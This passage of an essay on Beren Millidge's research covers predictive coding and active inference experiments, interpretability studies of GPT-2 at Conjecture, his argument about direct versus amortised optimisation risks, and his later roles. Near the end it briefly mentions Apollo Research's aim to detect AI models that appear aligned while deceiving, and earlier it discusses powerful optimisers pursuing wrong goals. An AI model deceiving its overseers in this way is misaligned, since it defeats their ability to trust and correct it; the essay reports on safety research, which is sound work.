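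Goemaere argues that a network stopped this early is running a different algorithm. If so, some of the benchmark's poor results reflect unfinished settling, and exact predictive coding might do better. The same doubt applies to one result for prospective configuration. Under Goemaere's rough rule, a network needs at least as many steps as the cube of its number of layers. A four-layer network would need at least 64, close to what Song and colleagues typically used. They also reported faster learning in a 15-layer network, which would need at least 3,375 steps, but their limit was 128.

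Goemaere and colleagues published a remedy called ePC in 2025. It uses backpropagation to carry the error signals while the network settles, and it reaches the same settled state 100 to 1,000 times faster. It gives up the biological constraints entirely, so it is useful for finding out what exact predictive coding would do in a deep network.

In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues used another approach to train predictive coding networks with more than 100 layers. Their parameterisation, a rule for scaling quantities such as weights and learning rates with the size of the network, keeps training stable, so depth alone is no longer a barrier. But in *Can We Scale Predictive Coding?* (2026), Innocenti writes that matching backpropagation on large datasets remains an open challenge. With this kind of scaling, networks much wider than they are deep also learn almost as they would with backpropagation,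 so predictive coding may lose what makes it different as networks grow.

In 2023 Millidge predicted that predictive coding would not compete with backpropagation on GPUs, because a GPU has to simulate the settling, which will always be slower than a direct backward pass. So far he has been right. Pinchetti and colleagues wrote their code for speed, and a small fully connected network took about as long to train with either method. But with VGG-7 on Tiny ImageNet, one pass through the data took 54.6 seconds with predictive coding, compared with 7.6 seconds with backpropagation. ePC narrows the gap, but a method that runs backpropagation repeatedly while it settles can hardly be faster per update than one that runs it once.

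Millidge left open two possible solutions: predictive coding might need fewer updates, or analogue hardware might do the settling physically. The evidence for the first still comes mainly from small networks. Innocenti thinks predictive coding will need analogue hardware to beat backpropagation, but whether such hardware can run it is unknown.

### Active inference agents

Millidge also ran experiments on action. Most active inference programs before 2019 ran in very small simulated environments because they scored every possible plan separately. *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (Millidge, 2019) replaced this search with neural networks. One network predicts the next state. Another estimates the expected free energy of each action, using the immediate reward and information gain plus its own estimate for the following step. A third chooses actions and is trained to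 favour those with low expected free energy while keeping its choices as random as possible.

The agent balanced a pole on a cart, swung up a two-jointed pendulum and landed a simulated spacecraft. Millidge compared it with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, and actor-critic, which learns values and a separate policy. Both used networks of similar size and the same training settings. Millidge described the results as comparable and later wrote in a thesis that the agent sometimes did better.

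The similar scores are unsurprising because the algorithms are so similar. The network that scores actions learns in nearly the same way as Q-learning, and the preference for random choices is the central idea of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, as Millidge's paper notes. The tasks also gave the agent little to be curious about. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) points out that the code implements a fully observable task, although the mathematics covers hidden states. Millidge's paper also describes its tasks as fully observable. With nothing hidden to discover, the curiosity term could only reward visits to places where the agent's own model predicted badly.

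In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020), Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues tested curiosity in an agent that learns several models of its world and plans ahead with them. The agent's objective rewards it for going where the models disagree, because it has something to learn there.

| Task | Reward | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Only at the goal | The same agent without information gain; an agent that seeks unpredictable outcomes | Optimal after one episode; the others did poorly on average |
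| Cup Catch | Only at the goal | The same two agents | No clear difference; all took about 20 episodes |
| Half Cheetah, running and flipping | Frequent | Soft actor-critic, which learns without a model of the world, after 100 episodes | Substantially higher reward |
| Ant Maze | None | Random actions | Covered substantially more of the maze |

Mountain Car is the most informative comparison because the car has to explore before it finds any reward. An otherwise identical agent without information gain stayed in the region that random actions can reach. In Cup Catch, random actions are enough to find the goal, which is probably why information gain did not help.

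But information gain is not unique to active inference. Earlier reinforcement learning methods listed in an appendix to the paper also used it as a bonus, including one that Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016. Another likely explanation for the Half Cheetah result is that the agent plans with a learned model, while soft actor-critic does not. Methods with a model need far less experience, according to the same appendix. The Ant Maze result shows only that directed exploration works better than undirected exploration.

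So the gains came from an exploration bonus and from planning, both of which other methods also use. Active inference contributed a single objective from which the bonus can be derived, rather than added by hand. This justifies the bonus more neatly, but these experiments give no evidence that it makes an agent perform better than the same bonus would in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What small experiments say about brains and large models

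Experiments of this size are good for isolating a mechanism. The bear's network is small enough to check by hand, and Mountain Car shows what an agent without curiosity fails to do. But they are a poor guide to what happens at scale. The five-layer results in the benchmark suggested that predictive coding matches backpropagation, but at 18 layers its best variant was 23 percentage points behind. The 2020 paper predicted that extending its method to networks such as ResNets and transformers would be fairly straightforward. That may be true of a method that copies the gradients, if the extra computation for the settling steps is acceptable, but it is little evidence that the unmodified algorithm would scale.

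Results on image datasets cannot settle how brains learn either, because a brain might use a rule that does badly on a GPU. Recordings of neural activity would be a better test. In Max and colleagues' cortical model, an adjustable setting controls how strongly error signals change neural activity. When the effect is weak, the model learns in a way similar to backpropagation. As it gets stronger, activity moves towards a target before the synapses change, as in prospective configuration. Experimenters could therefore compare the two accounts by measuring how far neurons change their activity after feedback and before their synapses change. Song and colleagues cite recordings in which a juice reward quickly altered activity in several cortical regions. This fits their theory, but a stronger test would be whether the altered pattern matches the one the animal's neurons produce unprompted once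 it has learned.

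## Studies of language models at Conjecture and the move to Zyphra

### From neuroscience to Conjecture

In the 2023 essay where he called the equivalence with backpropagation a dead end, Millidge also explained why he stopped working on the brain. He had once believed that understanding how the brain assigns credit would be necessary, or at least very helpful, for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. By 2023 he thought that larger networks, simple training objectives and backpropagation would soon produce AGI without help from neuroscience, so he saw AI safety as the more pressing problem. He also felt that he understood predictive coding and active inference pretty well, and he wanted to work on something intellectually new.

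The essay mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so Millidge wrote it about half a year or more after changing fields, and his reasons may seem neater in hindsight than they were. He recalls that before his master's degree in 2016 he had already read some of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and thought AI was important but potentially dangerous.

Millidge joined Conjecture in September 2022, six months after Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in London to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Conjecture (2022) explained at its launch that the founders chose a for-profit company with outside investors because they expected it to grow faster that way. They planned to write conceptual essays and to work on interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Millidge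 was head of research until May 2023. He managed four full-time researchers and two interns, and worked mainly on the interpretability of language models.

### Reading weight matrices as lists of words

In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable* (2022), Millidge and Black looked for meaning directly in the weights of GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. Like other transformers, GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A series of blocks then processes each vector and adds the results to it. Finally, the model multiplies the resulting vector by a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens that match best are its predictions for the next token.

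The blocks do much of their work by multiplying vectors by weight matrices. Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix M as a sum:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the input lies along one direction, vᵢ, multiplies that amount by the singular value σᵢ and puts the result along an output direction, uᵢ. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The terms run from largest singular value to smallest. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Both directions mix the two coordinates, so someone who studied one coordinate at a time, as researchers do with single neurons, would miss them.

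Many of GPT-2's matrices read from or write to the same vector that the model finally turns into tokens, so a singular direction can also be compared with the stored token vectors. Suppose the direction is (0.7, 0.7) and the vectors for "fire", "the" and "ice" are (0.9, 0.8), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.8, −0.9). The scores are about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, so "fire" ranks highest and "ice" lowest. Millidge and Black found a real direction much like this in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, in an attention head, a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. Another head in that layer had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Random matrices gave no such clusters of related words.

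They also studied the feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each token separately and had been hard to explain with other methods. They hand-labelled 960 directions from the input weights of GPT-2 medium's 24 MLPs in about six hours, counting a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its listed tokens fitted a single theme. Most directions in the first few blocks made little sense, but the interpretable share rose with depth, and in the later blocks they judged about 70–80% of the top 50 directions highly interpretable.

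To cover more models, Millidge and Black had GPT-3 name the theme of each list and used a second prompt to check the answer. This method again rated about 70–80% of directions as interpretable, across the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large. When they judged the lists by hand, directions with smaller singular values were harder to interpret, but GPT-3 found no such decline, which they called a major inconsistency. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the checking prompt only partly corrected this. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though the contrast with random matrices makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to wishful reading.

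The editing tests are better evidence that the directions affect the model's output. Subtracting σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from a matrix deletes one direction and leaves the others unchanged. When Millidge and Black deleted the "fire" direction, the model became much less likely to output "fire" after a prompt that strongly suggested it, and deleting other directions had less effect. Deleting an "ice" direction made "fire" more likely. But a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because many parts of the network contribute to the same output. One reader asked for a more useful demonstration, such as an edit that made a model less toxic.

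Other readers questioned the method itself, because a little noise can mix the directions of two singular values that are nearly equal. In the extreme case of the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), both values are 1 and any two directions at right angles are valid singular directions. Millidge replied that the values in the attention matrix he had plotted were far enough apart. The problem partly remains, since *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, the documentation for a version of the method in the widely used TransformerLens library, warns that numerical instability makes results differ between devices.

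A deeper objection was that the decomposition cannot return more directions than the matrix has dimensions. If a model with 768 dimensions uses 10,000 features, most of those features cannot be among the directions returned. Millidge replied that he wanted to collect the easy information with linear methods first.

Later papers have extended the idea. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits attention heads and MLPs into singular directions and finds independent computations within a single component. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) measures how much each direction contributes to GPT-2's predictions, which adds some causal evidence to the little that the 2022 tests supplied. But *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) reports signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, so a study of only the top 50 directions may miss some of what a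 model has learned.

### Sparse autoencoders

Millidge's other main study at Conjecture addressed superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This works because only a few features are active at any moment, so their directions can overlap without much interference. But a single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity.

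Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tried to recover the separate features with a very simple network. It takes a vector x of activity from inside a model and computes a long list of coefficients c, none of them negative. It then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, the columns of a matrix D. Training minimises, up to scaling,

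‖x − Dc‖² + α Σ cᵢ

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and x is (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can rebuild x with coefficients 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. The third can rebuild it alone with a coefficient of 1, so the penalty favours the reconstruction with one active feature.

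A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the learned directions are the ones the model uses. To test this, the team made artificial data from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. For each true feature, the team found the most similar learned direction, then averaged the similarities. With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered the features almost completely, even when it had up to eight times as many directions as it needed. The largest suitable penalty was nearly ten times the smallest. The team had not expected such a simple method to work so well. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) independently reproduced the result.

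The results on a small six-layer language model were much weaker. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the team looked for indirect signs that had accompanied success on the artificial data. Autoencoders of different sizes should learn the same features, but they often learned quite different ones. Oversized autoencoders should also contain units that never activate, but even the largest had none. The team took this as very tentative evidence that a model with 256 dimensions might hold more than 100,000 features. One author later regretted publishing the number because many readers had taken it too seriously.

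In early 2023 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again on a far smaller model, with only 64 neurons in the layer they studied. In *Minor sparse coding update*, they compared the new results with the artificial data. As *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (2023) explains, the two now looked much more alike, and they suspected that they had badly undertrained the earlier autoencoders. From a labelled sample they estimated that the layer had about 600 features a person could easily name, including one that responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

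Later in 2023, two teams applied sparse autoencoders to language models with more success. One of the 2022 authors supervised the first team, and the second was at Anthropic, which had investigated the approach independently. The supervising author guessed that the original post had sped up this research by between a few days and four months, which seems reasonable because others were close to the same result.

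The method became a standard tool, but its problems have also become clearer. The penalty makes the coefficients too small. For example, if the correct output is 2 and the autoencoder minimizes the squared error plus the size of its output, it will output 1.5. The same author also thought the learned features were probably too fine-grained and might not be the ones that matter most to the model's computation.

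*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) raises a more serious doubt, because its quality scores for sparse autoencoders were broadly similar whether the transformer was trained or had random weights. Some of the apparent meaning may therefore come from patterns in the text that survive even in an untrained network. A trained model's features may still be real, but a high score is no longer evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. In 2026, work on the newer singular value method still described sparse autoencoders as a common choice, but criticised the resources they require and their approximation errors.

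### Polytopes and the limits of observation

Millidge was also the ninth of eleven authors on *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), which Black and Sharkey led. In a network whose units are either off or respond in proportion to their input, each pattern of on and off units corresponds to a flat-sided region of possible inputs, called a polytope. Within each region, the network acts as a single linear function. The paper proposes these regions, instead of neurons, as a possible basic unit for interpretation, and finds less polysemanticity at that level.

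All three studies examined networks after training, so they provide a different kind of evidence from the proofs and training runs in Millidge's earlier work. They can show that a pattern exists in a particular model, and an edit can show that the pattern affects an output, at least on the prompts tested. Neither result rules out a better description of the model or shows how it will behave on untested inputs. Millidge and Black compared reading weights to inspecting a program's source code without running it. This takes little computation and needs no test inputs, but it reveals little about what happens on any particular input. They thought it might reveal a model's average behaviour but miss the extreme behaviour that matters most for safety.

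### Direct and amortised optimisation

Millidge's best-known alignment argument from this period grew out of his PhD. In 2020, he and his Sussex colleagues wrote *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, and he lists the relationship between planning step by step and learning a ready-made policy among his main interests of those years. He applied this distinction to AI safety in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022).

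A direct optimiser works out each answer when it needs one. Bogacz's animal does this when it starts from a guess about the size of a piece of food and adjusts the guess until free energy stops falling. An amortised optimiser learns from many earlier problems and their solutions, then answers a new one in a single step. An animal that had learned to go straight from brightness to size would be amortising. The word comes from accounting: learning is expensive, but the cost spreads over every later use. In a notation that one reader suggested, the two are

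direct: g(x) = the y that minimises L(y) for the problem x

amortised: g(x) = f_φ(x), where φ minimises the average of L(y, f_φ(x)) over a dataset of solved problems

Here L measures how bad an answer is, and φ stands for the network's weights. The minimisation in the first line happens every time the system acts, while the minimisation in the second happens only during training.

Millidge argued that direct and amortised optimisers carry different risks. Given enough computing power, a direct optimiser can find solutions unlike anything it has done before. A chess program that searches can become arbitrarily strong from the rules alone, whereas one that amortises must learn from millions of games. If a very powerful AI were a direct optimiser, its safety would depend almost entirely on whether its goal was right. Much of the older writing on AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's, is based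 on this picture.

An amortised system stays closer to its training data. More computing power helps it fit that data better, so if dangerous behaviour is rare in the data, improvement should make the system safer, and the main danger is that it generalises wrongly. For the same reason, Millidge thought it useless to ask a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves alignment. A better model would only imitate more accurately what people today would write under that title. Developers of amortised systems therefore need to get the dataset right as well as the reward, and they should see fewer sudden jumps in ability.

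He expected AGI to combine the two and to be mostly amortised, as he thought people are, though he was very unsure. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, already combined the two by using learned guesses to guide a search.

Millidge posted a version of *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* as part of his work at Conjecture. One reader replied that modelling a distribution does not make a system benign, because almost any task can take that form, including imitating a dangerous planner. The reader's main worry was that training would eventually produce networks that carry out their own search. Millidge had addressed this possibility only in a postscript, where he argued that a network with a fixed number of layers has little room for a powerful search, but that one could develop across many steps if the model reads its own earlier output. Another reader expected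 people to build planners on top of language models, as the program AutoGPT already did.

The objection is strong. The distinction usefully describes how a system reaches its answers, but the reassuring part of the argument holds only while the system stays mostly amortised. Language models that reason at length and act as agents have moved away from that. Millidge seems to have seen the risk, since he later commented that most of the danger lay in systems combining the two approaches, compared with simply scaling up generative models.

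### Conjecture's record and its critics

Two months after Millidge arrived, Conjecture published *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), which concluded that most of the company's efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Conjecture called the current practical use of the polytope research "negligible" and regretted spending so long polishing it. The company decided to run shorter projects and publish rougher results. Most of the period under review came before Millidge joined, and the singular value and sparse autoencoder posts appeared in the weeks after the retrospective.

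In June 2023, after Millidge had left, two anonymous outside critics, one of them a technical safety researcher, wrote in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) that Conjecture's research was generally below the standard of an average machine learning conference paper, with unclear hypotheses and apparently cherry-picked evidence. They also criticised its leadership, its rapid growth and its lack of a clear plan for balancing profit with safety. They looked closely at three outputs: an essay on language models as simulators, the polytope work and a policy on keeping dangerous research secret. Millidge co-authored only the polytope work, and the policy predated his arrival.

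Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" that relied on outdated information and private conversations, and declined to answer it point by point. It agreed that its research output had been weak and noted that it had already said so. A commenter defended the company, arguing that it had labelled most of its posts as preliminary and that a team looking for rare breakthroughs should expect many failures. Another commenter asked how anyone could judge such a team except by its results.

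The sparse autoencoder work partly supports each side. Its language-model results were not ready for a conference, and the figure of 100,000 features misled people. But because the team did not wait for a finished paper, other researchers could use the toy result within months.

### Apollo Research, Zyphra and old questions

In May 2023 Millidge left Conjecture and co-founded Apollo Research, also in London, with three others. Apollo Research (2023) set out to detect deception in AI models, where a model appears aligned but isn't, by testing models' behaviour and studying their internals. Its initial plan included work on superposition. Sharkey and Braun also worked there. Millidge helped raise the organisation's first funds, set its direction and hire its initial team. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023.

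He left in July, after about two months. His curriculum vitae lists the reason as "Left to start Zyphra". Zyphra builds foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, so he moved from safety research to developing AI. He had given concern about safety as a reason for leaving neuroscience, but that concern does not explain this change.

Some of his newer work returns to his earlier questions. In 2023 he named learning across time as an unsolved part of credit assignment, and his *Generalizing E-prop to Deep Networks* (2025) takes up a rule that lets recurrent networks learn from local traces of past activity. *Hybrid Associative Memories* (2026) goes back to his Oxford work on how networks store and retrieve patterns. As Millidge describes it, a component that needs little computation processes most of a text and passes only the tokens it predicts poorly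 to one that needs more, much as predictive coding passes on only prediction errors. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines whether large models lose the ability to keep learning, which is close to the continual learning problem that he and Song tested in small networks.
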